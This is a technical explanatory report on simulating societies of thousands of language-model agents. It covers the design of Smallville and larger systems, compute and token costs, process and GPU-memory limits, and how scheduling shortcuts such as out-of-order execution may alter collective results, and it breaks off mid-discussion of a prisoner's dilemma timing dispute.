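# Scaling simulated societies to thousands of language-model agents: the engineering shortcuts and their effect on collective behaviour

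## What is a simulated society of language-model agents?

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer simulation in which many individuals, called agents, share one world and a large language model makes some or all of their decisions. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Each agent has a profile, which may include a name, occupation and traits, and a state that changes as the simulation runs. Researchers put the agents in a simulated town, city or social network, let them interact, and study how the group behaves.

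Simulated societies of language-model agents grew out of agent-based modelling, a decades-old practice in which researchers write simple rules for individuals and watch what patterns appear in the population. One of its best-known results, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is that cooperation and norms can arise among self-interested agents. Those older agents had no language. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSociety* that models of opinion often represent a person's view as a number and a conversation as an equation. Language-model agents talk in sentences and draw on what the model learned about the world in training. But nearly everything an agent does requires a model call, which is one request to a language model, with its input and output text.

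### One agent's decision

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a small virtual town of 25 agents run on a version of ChatGPT. Many later systems borrow its agent design. One resident, the pharmacist John Lin, illustrates how an agent makes a single decision.

The researchers wrote a one-paragraph profile of John. He runs the pharmacy and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He has known the couple next door for a few years. The program splits the profile at its semicolons and stores the pieces as John's first memories.

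**Memory.** From then on, whatever John does or perceives goes into a memory stream, a dated list of plain sentences. The list soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the program has to select. It scores each memory on three counts:

- Recency starts high and decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a mark from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
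- Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the present situation, which the program computes from numerical representations of the two texts.

The program rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts the top-ranked memories into the prompt until the space runs out.

**Perception.** At 4:56 pm on 13 February, John is home early from work. The game server passes him everything within a fixed visual range, including Eddy taking a short walk in the garden.

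The program now sends the language model a prompt containing the time, what John is doing, the observation about Eddy, and summaries of John's character and relevant memories. Those memories are that Eddy is working on a composition and that he likes to walk while he thinks about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether and how John should react. The model outputs a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the composition.

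**Action.** The program rewrites John's plan for the rest of the day and generates his opening line. Eddy receives that line as a new observation, which triggers his own retrieval and model call. The two take turns this way until one of them ends the conversation.

The program also has to carry out each action in the simulated world. For Eddy's walk, it prompts the model to pick a building from the ones Eddy knows, then an area within it, and so on down to the garden. An ordinary path-finding algorithm then moves his figure there. When Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, makes an espresso, another call to the model changes the coffee machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee". Any agent who comes within range can then perceive the change.

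Even the trivial garden scene takes two prompts to summarize John's memories of Eddy, one to decide what he does, at least one to redo his plan, one for each line of dialogue and one to score each new memory.

Two slower processes, planning and reflection, run alongside this one. In planning, the model drafts each agent's day in five to eight blocks, then breaks these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. When the model instead chose each action afresh, the student Klaus Mueller ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm. Reflection starts once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model then draws general conclusions from the agent's latest 100 records, for instance that Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions go into the memory stream as new memories.

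This report uses words like "perceive" and "decide" as shorthand. Park and colleagues likewise warn that their agents' behaviour is meant to be believable and does not imply genuine agency.

### The loop, and what the town did

A simulation repeats this decision over all agents and over time. The unit in which simulated time advances is the time step, and in Smallville each step goes as follows:

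1. The server reads what the agents have done, moves their figures and updates the objects they are using.
2. It sends each agent the people and things within its visual range.
3. Each agent stores these observations, and the model determines whether it carries on with its plan or reacts.
4. The resulting actions go into the server's record, and the clock moves on.

The builder chooses how long each step lasts. In a three-agent café that van Duijn and colleagues set up for their students, a step is ten seconds of game time, so a day has 8,640 steps. With three-minute steps, a day has 480.

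Park and colleagues ran their town for two game days and then interviewed all 25 agents. They were looking for collective outcomes, which are quantities measured on the whole population, such as the size of a cascade, the spread of opinions or the depletion of a shared resource. At the start, only Isabella knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents (52%) knew, and the researchers could trace each case to a particular conversation. The number of agents who knew that a resident named Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs). Twelve agents got an invitation to the party and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

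These results come from one run, in a town so small that each agent accounts for four percentage points. The researchers also found the agents too agreeable, probably because developers had tuned the underlying model to follow instructions. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her. Invitations may well spread faster among such agents than among people.

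### Three larger societies

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, tests how far AI agents can get towards a civilisation of their own, with specialised roles, government and culture. The agents live in Minecraft, a video game about digging, crafting and building. Each agent has ten modules, for functions such as memory, speech and goals, which run at the same time but at different speeds. A controller module makes the high-level decisions and passes them to the rest, so that an agent that promises someone a pickaxe does not go exploring instead. Most of the experiments were modest in size. In villages of 30, agents took up roles such as farmer, miner or guard, and in a group of 29 they paid taxes and voted on the tax law. The largest run that the team analysed had 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside, with 20 "priests" who spread a parody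 religion. The team also tried more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the game server and some agents stopped responding from time to time.

AgentSociety, from Tsinghua University, is a simulated city with an economy. Piao and colleagues ran it with over 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions, or roughly 500 per agent per day. Agents travel on a real road network by car, bus, taxi or on foot. They have family, friends and colleagues, with the closeness of each tie scored from 0 to 100, and they work for firms, pay income tax and keep savings in banks. Each agent also has emotions, needs and attitudes that events can change. The system is meant to be a test bed for social science and policy, and the team used it to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability. Piao and colleagues say the economy leaves out unemployment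 and wage bargaining, which a study of basic income would ideally include.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can simulate the social media platforms X and Reddit with up to one million agents. It stores users, posts and follow relations in a database. A recommendation system picks the posts that each agent sees, and the agent chooses among 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, following, commenting or doing nothing. Each time step represents three minutes, and agents become active according to 24 individual probabilities, one for each hour of the day. *OASIS* aims to reproduce known group phenomena: the spread of information, polarisation and herd behaviour. Many of its experiments are far smaller than one million agents. To study how posts spread, for example, it recreates 198 real cases with 100 to 700 users each.

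### Why so many agents, and to what end

The simplest reason to simulate a large population is that the system being studied is large. Real platforms have millions of users, and a rumour can spread from one community to another only if there are several communities. Ahn and colleagues could compare which ideas caught on in different towns only because they ran several towns at once. But their suggestion that ideas need a certain density of people to spread rests on that single 500-agent run.

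Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the number of agents changes how they behave. They report that larger groups showed stronger group dynamics and more diverse and helpful opinions, and they compare this to the way some abilities of language models appear only at sufficient scale. The analogy is only suggestive, because what holds for the size of a neural network need not hold for the number of agents in a simulation. Yang and colleagues also call the importance of scale in such simulations largely unexplored.

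What counts as a good simulation also depends on what it is for, and here the field has two aims that are easy to confuse. Piao and colleagues want to explain and predict human society. Ahn and colleagues want to know what groups of AI agents do, and treat progress towards a civilisation as a benchmark of the agents' ability. (The 25-agent town does not quite fit either. Its test was whether 100 human evaluators found the agents' answers believable.)

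If the aim is to predict people, the agents have to behave as people do, and it hardly matters what produces the behaviour. In AgentSociety, for example, once an agent wants to go to a café, a formula picks which one, with each café's probability proportional to its attractiveness divided by its distance raised to some power. Piao and colleagues chose the formula because it reduces the language model's work and matches the way people move around a city. This suits their aim if the match is good. For someone who studies AI agents for their own sake, the formula removes part of what they want to study, even if it matches data on human travel. That researcher needs simulated agents with the same model, memory and prompts as the agents the question is about.

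The same result can be an error or a discovery, depending on the simulation's aim. Yang and colleagues found that the agents in OASIS were more likely than humans to follow the herd. This counts against OASIS as a forecast of what Reddit users will do, but it is informative about how a crowd of AI agents would behave on such a platform.

Both aims face a problem that van Duijn and colleagues raise about Project Sid. Farmers, miners, guards and taxes are common in language models' training text, so when agents settle into these roles, it is hard to tell whether the roles emerged from their interaction or the model simply retrieved them. Ahn and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that agents built on human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

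### Shortcuts

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a large simulation as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. If a million agents each made a full decision every three minutes, one simulated day would contain 480 million decisions. Nobody runs a society that way, so builders take shortcuts. A shortcut here is any engineering choice that makes a run need less computation than one full model decision per agent per time step.

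The hourly probabilities in OASIS and the café formula in AgentSociety are both shortcuts. AgentTorch, a simulator that Yang and colleagues list with 8.4 million agents, reaches that number by querying the model for groups, such as those defined by age or gender, rather than for individuals. Every shortcut changes who acts, when they act, what information they use or what rule they follow, so any of them might also change a collective outcome. The shortcuts fall into five families.

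| Family | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| Timing | Lets agents get out of step. In out-of-order execution, some agents run ahead in simulated time when no other agent can yet affect them. |
| Activation | Wakes only some agents at each time step. In activation sampling, a random draw picks them. |
| Cheaper decisions | Uses a surrogate, meaning a small model or a rule, for routine decisions. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Some builders keep the better model for core agents (the few well-connected ones) and give ordinary agents the cheaper one. |
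| Shared answers | Queries the model once for each archetype, a group of agents with the same listed characteristics. |
| Trimmed agents | Has each agent reason at less length, see less or remember less. |

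## What does a large run cost, and what limits its size?

The cost of a run depends mainly on how often the agents call the language model and how much text each call involves. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually charge more for output than for input. A rough estimate takes two lines of arithmetic:

- model calls = agents × time steps × share of agents active per step × calls per activation
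- cost = model calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

Most shortcuts lower one of these terms. Activation sampling lowers the share of active agents, archetypes lower the number of calls, distillation lowers the price per token, and trimmed agents use fewer tokens. The exception is out-of-order execution, which reduces only waiting time and doesn't change the number of calls.

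Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, argue for estimating the cost of any system of language-model agents by counting how often the model runs, which lets a builder compare two designs without knowing how the model works internally. They assume that cost rises in proportion to model size and input length. In principle the computation grows with the square of the input length, but caching and other optimisations have brought it closer to linear, and providers charge by the token.

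The number of model calls depends as much on the length of a time step as on the number of agents. *GenWorld* (2026), a paper on a city simulator, considers 200,000 agents that each make a decision every 15 minutes. That is 96 decisions per agent and about 19 million model calls a day. With the three-minute steps of OASIS, the same population would need 96 million. The paper estimates that one call to a small local model takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, so 19 million calls made one after another would take between 111 and 444 days. GPUs can process many calls at once, but the total was still high enough that the simulator uses lookups in a precomputed table instead.

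The number of agents alone is therefore a poor guide to cost. *APS* (2026) includes a completed run of one million agents, all using the model, that took 8.0 million calls, or eight per agent. Simulating 30,000 AgentSociety agents for a single day takes more calls than that. Other efficiency tests from 2026 used far fewer agents. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) reports token savings for up to 10,000 agents, and *ScaleSim* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for up to 1,000.

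### One day of 30,000 agents

AgentSociety is a good example because its builders published detailed timings. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports runs with 1,000 to 30,000 agents on 24 NVIDIA A800 GPUs. Each GPU ran its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. Each time step, called a round, covers 300 simulated seconds, so a simulated day has 288 rounds. The figures below are for 30,000 agents in eight groups, which are explained later.

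| | Per round | Per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 29,870 | 8.6 million |
| Input tokens, at 348 per call | 10.4 million | 3.0 billion |
| Output tokens, at 62 per call | 1.9 million | 536 million |
| Computing time | 252 seconds | 20 hours |
| GPU time | 1.7 GPU-hours | about 480 GPU-hours |

The simulation ran slightly faster than real time. Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten rounds (50 simulated minutes), so the daily column is calculated as if the agents stayed equally busy around the clock, though they would presumably need fewer calls at night.

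In the formula, the share of active agents times the calls per activation is almost exactly one. Each agent gets one call every five minutes, with a prompt of perhaps 250 words. Each decision therefore involves much less processing than in Smallville, where John Lin's remark to his son took at least six calls. If AgentSociety's agents needed six calls per round with prompts of the same length, every figure in the daily column would be about six times as high.

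The cost of running the same day on a commercial model would depend on the model's token prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an input price of $10 per million tokens for the company's most capable model, and OpenAI's rate table lists an output price of $50. The same table lists GPT-6 Sol, the next model down, at $2 for input and $10 for output. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.10 and $0.50.

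| Model | Input for the day | Output for the day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $299 | $268 | about $570 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $5,990 | $5,360 | about $11,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $29,900 | $26,800 | about $56,700 |

A simulated month would cost about $17,000 on Luna and $1.7 million on Astra. Output makes up 15% of the tokens but nearly half the bill, so asking agents for shorter answers saves more money than cutting the same number of input tokens. These totals are approximate because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

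Renting GPUs would be cheaper than using Luna for the day only if the 480 GPU-hours cost less than about $1.20 each.

For Astra, $56,700 is close to a minimum because it is a reasoning model. It can generate intermediate text before its answer, and that text counts as output. If each call used 500 reasoning tokens, the day would cost about $215,000 more.

Discounts help only to a limited extent. Astra's input price falls to $1 per million tokens for cached text, which the provider has recently processed and can reuse. But even if every input token qualified, the simulated day would still cost almost $30,000, mostly for output. According to the vendor CloudZero, OpenAI also halves its prices for "batch" and "flex" processing. Batch processing suits work that can wait, such as labelling documents. A simulation has to finish each round before starting the next, so if each batch took an hour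 to come back, a simulated day would take 12 real days.

### Agents that hardly talk

The agents in the throughput test exchanged few messages for a simulated society. All 30,000 together made only about 71 calls to the message system per round, which comes to roughly 20,000 messages over a day, or 0.7 per agent. Piao and colleagues counted 9.08 messages per agent on a typical simulated day in AgentSociety, 13 times as many.

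The missing messages would add little to the bill directly. If each one took two calls, one to write it and one to react to it, every agent would need about 17 calls a day on top of its 287, an increase of 6%.

The indirect effects could be much larger, because what agents say to each other ends up in their memories and then in their prompts. Meyerson and Qiu analyse a comparable case in which two agents take turns fixing bugs and each rereads the entire conversation before every move, so the amount of text they read grows with the square of the number of turns. If each AgentSociety agent reread everything it had generated since midnight, its prompt would grow by 62 tokens per round, to around 18,000 tokens by the end of the day. The population's daily input would rise from 3 billion tokens to about 80 billion, and the bill on Luna from $570 to about $8,300.

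Few builders would let prompts grow like that, and Smallville scores memories partly to prevent it. But the calculation shows how much the compute required depends on prompt growth, which the throughput test barely exercised. The figure of 480 GPU-hours is for 30,000 agents that mostly don't interact. A study of rumours or polarisation needs agents that talk to each other, and could require a quite different amount of compute per agent.

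### When ten times the agents take eighteen times as long

The formula implies that a run with ten times as many agents costs ten times as much. Yang and colleagues found a different pattern when they timed OASIS at three sizes, in an experiment where agents on a simulated Reddit respond to false statements. The last column of the table gives GPU time per agent per step, so that their figures can be compared with those for AgentSociety with eight groups.

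| System | Agents | GPUs | Seconds per time step | GPU-seconds per agent per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 100 | 4 A100 | 20 | 0.79 |
| OASIS | 1,000 | 4 A100 | 50 | 0.20 |
| OASIS | 10,000 | 4 A100 | 900 | 0.36 |
| AgentSociety | 1,000 | 24 A800 | 14 | 0.33 |
| AgentSociety | 3,000 | 24 A800 | 29 | 0.23 |
| AgentSociety | 10,000 | 24 A800 | 81 | 0.20 |
| AgentSociety | 30,000 | 24 A800 | 252 | 0.20 |

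An OASIS step took 2.5 times as long with 1,000 agents as with 100, and 18 times as long with 10,000 as with 1,000. The first increase was smaller probably because 100 agents do not send enough requests to keep four GPUs busy, so the next few hundred add little time.

Some part of the simulation must have taken longer per agent in the largest run. A straight line through the times for the two smaller runs predicts just under 6 minutes for 10,000 agents, but the measured time was 15 minutes, so a fixed overhead per step can't explain the jump. Greater activity can't explain it either, because the agents wrote 14, 129 and 1,393 new comments per step at the three sizes, which is nearly in proportion to their number.

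Yang and colleagues do not break the time down, but two features of OASIS's design could slow large runs. An agent's memory includes the posts it has seen, along with their comments and the likes on those comments. If the number of posts stays the same while the population grows, each post collects more comments, so prompts get longer and each call takes more computing. All the agents also read from and write to one shared database, so requests may have to queue.

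In the version of OASIS that imitates X, the recommendation system also adds computation as the number of users grows. It scores each post for each user by multiplying three numbers: how recent the post is, how many followers its author has, and how similar its text is to the user's profile and recent posts. Ten times as many users write about ten times as many posts, so there are about a hundred times as many pairs to score. In the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues analysed 733,824 posts generated by agents. Scoring each of those for every user would mean scoring over 700 billion pairs. This can't explain the timings in the table, which come from the Reddit version, because that version ranks posts by a single "hot score" that is the same for everyone.

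AgentSociety's cost per agent, by contrast, barely changed between 10,000 and 30,000 agents. Pan and colleagues likewise found that the time for an AgentSociety step grew roughly linearly from 25 to 1,000 agents. So faster-than-linear growth isn't inevitable. But the two systems are not quite comparable, because OASIS agents read what thousands of others have written, while those in the AgentSociety test exchanged almost nothing. The more agents interact, the less a small pilot run will probably reveal about the cost of a large one. Anyone planning a large run would do well to time test runs of at least two sizes close to the intended one.

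With 10,000 agents, OASIS took 15 minutes to simulate three minutes. At that pace, a full simulated day would take five days and 480 GPU-hours, about as many GPU-hours as AgentSociety needs for three times as many agents. The Reddit experiments ran for only 30 or 40 steps, or at most two simulated hours.

### Processes, ports and memory

A run can fail long before its budget is spent. The most natural way to program a society is to give each agent its own process (a separate running program), with its own connections to the language model, the message system, the simulated city, the database and the service that records statistics. Zhang and colleagues first tried something close to this, and it failed for two reasons.

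Network ports and memory both limit how many agents can run as separate processes. A port is a numbered endpoint that a computer uses for a connection, and Piao and colleagues give the upper limit as 65,535. With five connections each, 30,000 agents would need 150,000 ports. Once the ports run out, new connections fail and the program crashes. Each process also needs some memory before its agent does anything. Even at an assumed 100 megabytes per process, 30,000 processes would take up 3 terabytes.

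The solution was to put many agents into one process. The program divides the agents evenly into groups, each sharing one set of connections. With eight groups, 30,000 agents need eight processes and about 40 connection clients. This works because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model to answer. While one agent waits, the process runs another, so thousands can have requests under way at once.

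Choosing the number of groups takes care. With 30,000 agents, a round took 327 seconds with four groups, which is slower than real time, and 252 seconds with eight, which is faster. With 16 groups, the run collapsed because too many requests to the model failed.

Zhang and colleagues' timings suggest that four groups were too few because requests queued for each group's shared connection. An agent queries the simulated city seven or eight times per round, for example to find out where it is. In the test with 1,000 agents, the average wait for a response was 88 milliseconds with 4 groups, 45 with 8, 21 with 16 and 11 with 32. The wait roughly halved each time the number of groups doubled, which is consistent with queuing. With 30,000 agents in four groups, it reached 4.1 seconds.

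The model was still the larger bottleneck. With agents in eight groups, the average call took 4.6 seconds for 1,000 agents and 123 seconds for 30,000. Nearly all of the 123 seconds was spent queuing, because generating 62 tokens takes little time and the 24 GPUs together completed only about 120 calls per second. More GPUs shorten the queue. In a separate test with 3,000 agents, speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs between 12 and 24, as long as all calls succeeded.

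Piao and colleagues got a different result when they ran 10,000 agents on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that they reached over the internet. A round took 5,681 seconds with 8 groups, but only 1,422 with 16 and 459 with 32. They attribute the speedup to better use of their machine's processor cores. Some of it may have come from the provider, however, because the average response time also went from 52.5 seconds to 3.5 and then 8.1. They scheduled the tests between 5 and 7 in the morning to avoid busy hours, but researchers who rent a model this way cannot fully control how long a run takes, because, as they note, load on the provider's servers makes response times fluctuate unpredictably.

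Grouping also limits a run's speed, because the groups are fixed and the whole system can only go as fast as the slowest one. Piao and colleagues leave rebalancing the groups during a run to future work.

Other parts of AgentSociety have spare capacity. Piao and colleagues tested the message system with 100,000 agents and reached about 44,700 messages per second. At that rate, a full day's conversation among 30,000 agents, at 9.08 messages each, would take about six seconds to process. Simulating the movement of a million people and vehicles around the city takes 0.17 seconds of computing per simulated second, or 50 seconds per round, which is noticeable but manageable. Some simulated worlds have less spare capacity. In Project Sid, for example, the Minecraft server was overloaded.

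### Memory on the GPU

GPU memory can also run short. Pan and colleagues study societies in which each agent keeps some of its own data on the GPU. This data may include an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives the agent its own version of the model, and a prefix cache, which stores the results of processing the fixed opening of its prompt. In their tests, one NVIDIA H100, a more recent GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold the data for about 125 agents. The other agents' data stayed in the computer's main memory until the program copied it to the GPU.

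Only about 20% of the agents were active at once, so in principle the GPU could hold the data for every agent that needed it. The difficulty is choosing which agents' data to keep. Standard software removes the data of the agent that has gone longest without calling the model. In a simulation this is often a mistake, because that agent may be about to finish its walk and need its next decision.

ScaleSim instead estimates how soon each agent will call the model again. For a walking agent, it uses the time left in the current action or the time until the agent could meet another (the distance between them divided by walking speed), whichever is shorter. In a simulation of spreading news, it counts the links between the agent and the source. It then loads the agents due next and removes those with the longest expected wait. This made runs up to 1.74 times as fast as with SGLang, a widely used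 program for serving language models, but at most 1.31 times as fast in a town where agents start conversations when they meet.

A method like this changes only where data is stored, so it shouldn't change how the agents behave. It can save time on moving and rebuilding data, but generating the text takes as long as before. The gain also depends on each agent having a lot of its own data. Pan and colleagues assumed that each agent had its own adapter, and the method would save less time where all the agents share one plain model.

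Running time can still limit a simulation's size when most decisions don't use a language model. *GASim* (2026) examines hybrid designs in which only core agents use the model and ordinary agents follow simple rules. It estimates that earlier hybrid systems would take more than 100 hours to update one million agents over 30 steps. Each update would take only about 12 milliseconds, but there would be 30 million of them, and a cheaper language model would make no difference to most of them.

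## Must all agents move in step?

Most simulated societies run in lockstep. In each time step, the program waits for every agent to decide, updates the world and then advances the clock. This keeps cause and effect in order, because no agent can react to something that hasn't happened yet, but it also makes every agent wait for the slowest one.

Builders can avoid some of this waiting without changing what any agent sees. In other systems, agents get out of step because the hardware is too slow, and the timing can then affect how the society behaves.

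### What lockstep wastes

Xie, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Metropolis*, recorded every model call in Smallville, the town of 25 agents, over 40 simulated days. An average day had 56,700 calls, and waiting for the model took up about 95% of the running time. Smallville's original program sent its calls one at a time. Even when Xie and colleagues let all the agents send calls at the same time within each step, only 1.94 calls were in progress on average. GPUs are most efficient when they process many calls together, so most of their capacity went unused, and extra GPUs would have helped little.

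Moving all agents in step is slow because their work is so uneven. Each step in Smallville covers ten seconds of simulated time, so the 25 agents take 216,000 turns between them in a simulated day, and they make roughly one model call for every four turns. On most turns an agent carries on walking, working or sleeping. Meanwhile another agent may need several calls in a row to plan its day or hold a conversation, and no agent can move to the next step until those calls finish.

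Most of this waiting is unnecessary. In the recorded days, an agent's next step depended on an average of 1.85 agents, counting itself, but lockstep makes it wait for all 25.

### How agents can run ahead

Computer processors solve a similar problem by running an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Xie and colleagues apply this technique, called out-of-order execution, to agents. Their scheduler lets an agent move ahead in simulated time as long as no agent further behind could still affect what it is about to see.

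To work this out, the scheduler needs to know how far agents can see and how fast they and their effects can travel. In Smallville an agent perceives everything within four grid cells, and nothing moves more than one cell per step. If agent A is ahead of agent B, the rule is:

B blocks A if distance ≤ (step A − step B + 1) × maximum speed + perception radius

Suppose Klaus (A) is four steps, or 40 seconds, ahead of Isabella (B). The limit is then (4 + 1) × 1 + 4 = 9 cells. Isabella's four unfinished steps could bring her, or the effects of something she does, four cells closer. Klaus's next step could take him one cell towards her, and from there he can see four cells. If she is nine cells away or less, he has to wait because he might miss something she has yet to do, but if she is ten cells away, he can go on.

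The limit grows by one cell with each extra step of lead. If the two stayed 100 cells apart in the 100-by-140-cell town, Klaus could get 95 steps ahead, or almost 16 minutes of game time, before he had to wait. Isabella never has to wait for Klaus, because the rule keeps him too far away for her to reach him while he is ahead of her in time.

The program applies the rule as follows:

1. A controller finds agents that are at the same step and within five cells of each other, and puts them into a cluster. An agent with nobody nearby forms a cluster alone.
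2. The controller checks whether anyone further behind blocks a member of the cluster. If not, the cluster joins a queue, in which clusters at earlier steps go first.
3. A worker process takes a cluster from the queue, and its agents make their model calls in parallel.
4. When they have all finished, the worker settles any conflicts, for example if two agents want the same bathroom, and writes the results into the shared world.
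5. The worker updates the record of who blocks whom, and the controller looks for clusters that can now move.

The order of the queue matters because one agent that falls behind can hold up many others. In a test with 500 agents on eight GPUs, handling earlier steps first cut the running time from 7,114 to 6,148 seconds.

### How much time this saves

Xie and colleagues compared their scheduler with a lockstep version in which agents already send their calls in parallel. The table shows results for a small Llama model on NVIDIA L4 GPUs. The busy hour starts at noon, when agents have long conversations, and the quiet hour starts at 6 am, when they are waking up.

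| Simulated period | Agents | GPUs | Speed relative to lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full day | 25 | 1 | 1.44 times |
| Full day | 25 | 8 | 1.67 times |
| Quiet hour | 25 | 8 | 1.28 times |
| Quiet hour | 500 | 8 | 2.79 times |
| Busy hour | 25 | 8 | 1.88 times |
| Busy hour | 500 | 8 | 4.15 times |
| Busy hour | 1,000 | 8 | 3.94 times |

The gain rises with the number of agents, then levels off once there are enough calls to keep the GPUs busy even in lockstep. This happened much sooner on a single GPU, where the speedup peaked at 1.87 times with 100 agents and then fell to 1.60. AgentSociety's run with 30,000 agents would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because its GPUs already had a long queue of calls and each agent made about one call per step.

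The larger tests also favoured the scheduler. To get 500 agents, Xie and colleagues placed 20 copies of Smallville side by side, each replaying a different recording. Agents from different copies never interact, so the scheduler never has to keep them in step. In a single town of 500 people, some would crowd into a market or a school. Agents within five cells of each other have to move together, and so do their neighbours' neighbours, so a crowd can form one large cluster that has to move in lockstep.

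All the speedups were measured in replays. The agents repeated their recorded movements and prompts, and the model generated text of the recorded length, which had no effect on what happened next. This allows a fair comparison of running times, but it cannot show whether the scheduler leaves behaviour unchanged, because the behaviour was fixed in advance. The claim that behaviour is unchanged depends on the derivation of the scheduler's rule, which is sound as long as the perception radius and maximum speed are correct.

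### When influence travels faster than agents

The maximum speed in the rule has to cover information as well as movement. This is easy in Smallville, where an agent can only change an adjacent cell. On a social media platform with a global feed, any user's post can appear to anyone in the next step. The maximum speed is then the width of the world per step, so every agent must wait for every other, and they all move in lockstep again. A market price that everyone sees would have the same effect.

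Towns can have this problem too. AgentSociety's agents message friends across the city. If a builder gave Smallville's agents phones but left the maximum speed at one cell per step, Isabella could send Klaus a message at 12:00 when he had already reached 12:16. He would get it 16 minutes late, having already done things that the message might have changed. Agents far from everyone else can run furthest ahead, so they would get the oldest news. A rumour might then appear to spread slowly to isolated people for a purely technical reason.

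Xie and colleagues suggest that the rule could extend to social networks, with distance counted in links instead of cells. It could, but agents would not get far ahead, because in many social networks most people are only a few links apart, and an account that everyone follows is one link from all of them. If news travels one link per step and each agent sees only its direct contacts, an agent would have to wait for someone six links away who was four steps behind, since (4 + 1) × 1 + 1 = 6.

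### Worlds that do not wait

In some simulations the world keeps moving while an agent thinks. *Project Sid* describes agents designed to play Minecraft with humans, who expect quick replies. Each agent's ten modules therefore run concurrently, in a design called PIANO, and read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Reflexes run on small, fast neural networks and don't wait for the slower planning and reflection, so an agent can respond to an immediate threat before it finishes planning.

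In a world like this, the speed of the hardware affects behaviour. In one of the project's experiments, 50 agents lived through 12 game days in four hours, so game time passed 72 times as fast as real time. An agent that waits five seconds for the model's reply loses six minutes of its game day. Slow calls therefore leave an agent with fewer decisions, whereas in lockstep they would lengthen the run without changing how many decisions each agent gets.

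This complicates comparisons between models. *Project Sid* reports that its agents collected items so successfully only with GPT-4o, the newest model the team tried. A newer model may well make better choices, but if the game keeps running while agents decide, a faster model can also make more choices.

The server overload in the runs with more than 1,000 agents could also distort results because, to other agents, an agent frozen by the server looks the same as one that is ignoring them. A log of conversations might not show the difference either. If agents freeze more often in crowded places, where the server load is higher, contact fails most where ideas should spread fastest. A researcher could mistake this for a natural limit on how far a religion or a fashion can spread.

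AgentSociety takes more care to keep its agents' clocks aligned, by making every group wait for the slowest one before the next round starts. But some model calls fail, so an agent can take part in a round without getting a decision. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests with 3,000 agents, only about 85% of calls succeeded.

The effect of such failures depends on how many calls a decision takes. At one call per round, an agent would lose about 43 of its 288 daily decisions. A decision as elaborate as John Lin's in Smallville needs at least six calls, and all six would succeed only 38% of the time. All the calls for a ten-line conversation would succeed 20% of the time. These estimates assume that calls fail independently and that the program doesn't retry them. But failures are likely to come in bursts when many agents try to act at once, for instance when a hurricane approaches or an inflammatory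 message spreads. A daily average would hide these bursts, so it would be more useful to report the success rate for each time step, along with what an agent does when its call fails.

Timing can matter even within a step. OASIS has time stamps within each three-minute step, and the stamps can affect who sees a post because its recommendation system for X favours recent posts. If the stamps follow the order in which model calls finish, a long post or a busy GPU could change a post's ranking. Random time stamps would avoid this.

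### A dispute over a simulated clock

Long before language models existed, researchers were arguing about whether the timing of agents' moves can produce a simulation's results. Their example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

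In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a version in *Nature* in which the players sit on a grid. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. In every generation, the players add up what they earn from playing with their neighbours, and then each copies whoever earned most in its neighbourhood. Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in shifting patterns. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators reached the same value regardless of how the grid started. Karl Sigmund took the results as evidence that territory favours cooperation among living things.

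Nowak and May's players all updated at the same instant. In *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) objected that social systems seldom have such a global clock. They repeated the game on a 99 by 99 grid of players with a single defector in the centre. Simultaneous updates produced the same pattern that Nowak and May had found. When they updated one random player at a time, at the same average rate, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that this happened whenever the grid started with at least one defector.

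A small calculation shows why the order of updates can matter so much. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, a defector earns 1.9 from each cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Each player meets its eight neighbours and, in this version of the game, itself. A straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors.

- A defector on the border touches three cooperators and earns 5.7. A cooperator on the border earns 6, so the defectors on the border copy the cooperators.
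- If all the defectors on the border switch at once, the border moves forward by a row and the same thing can happen again.
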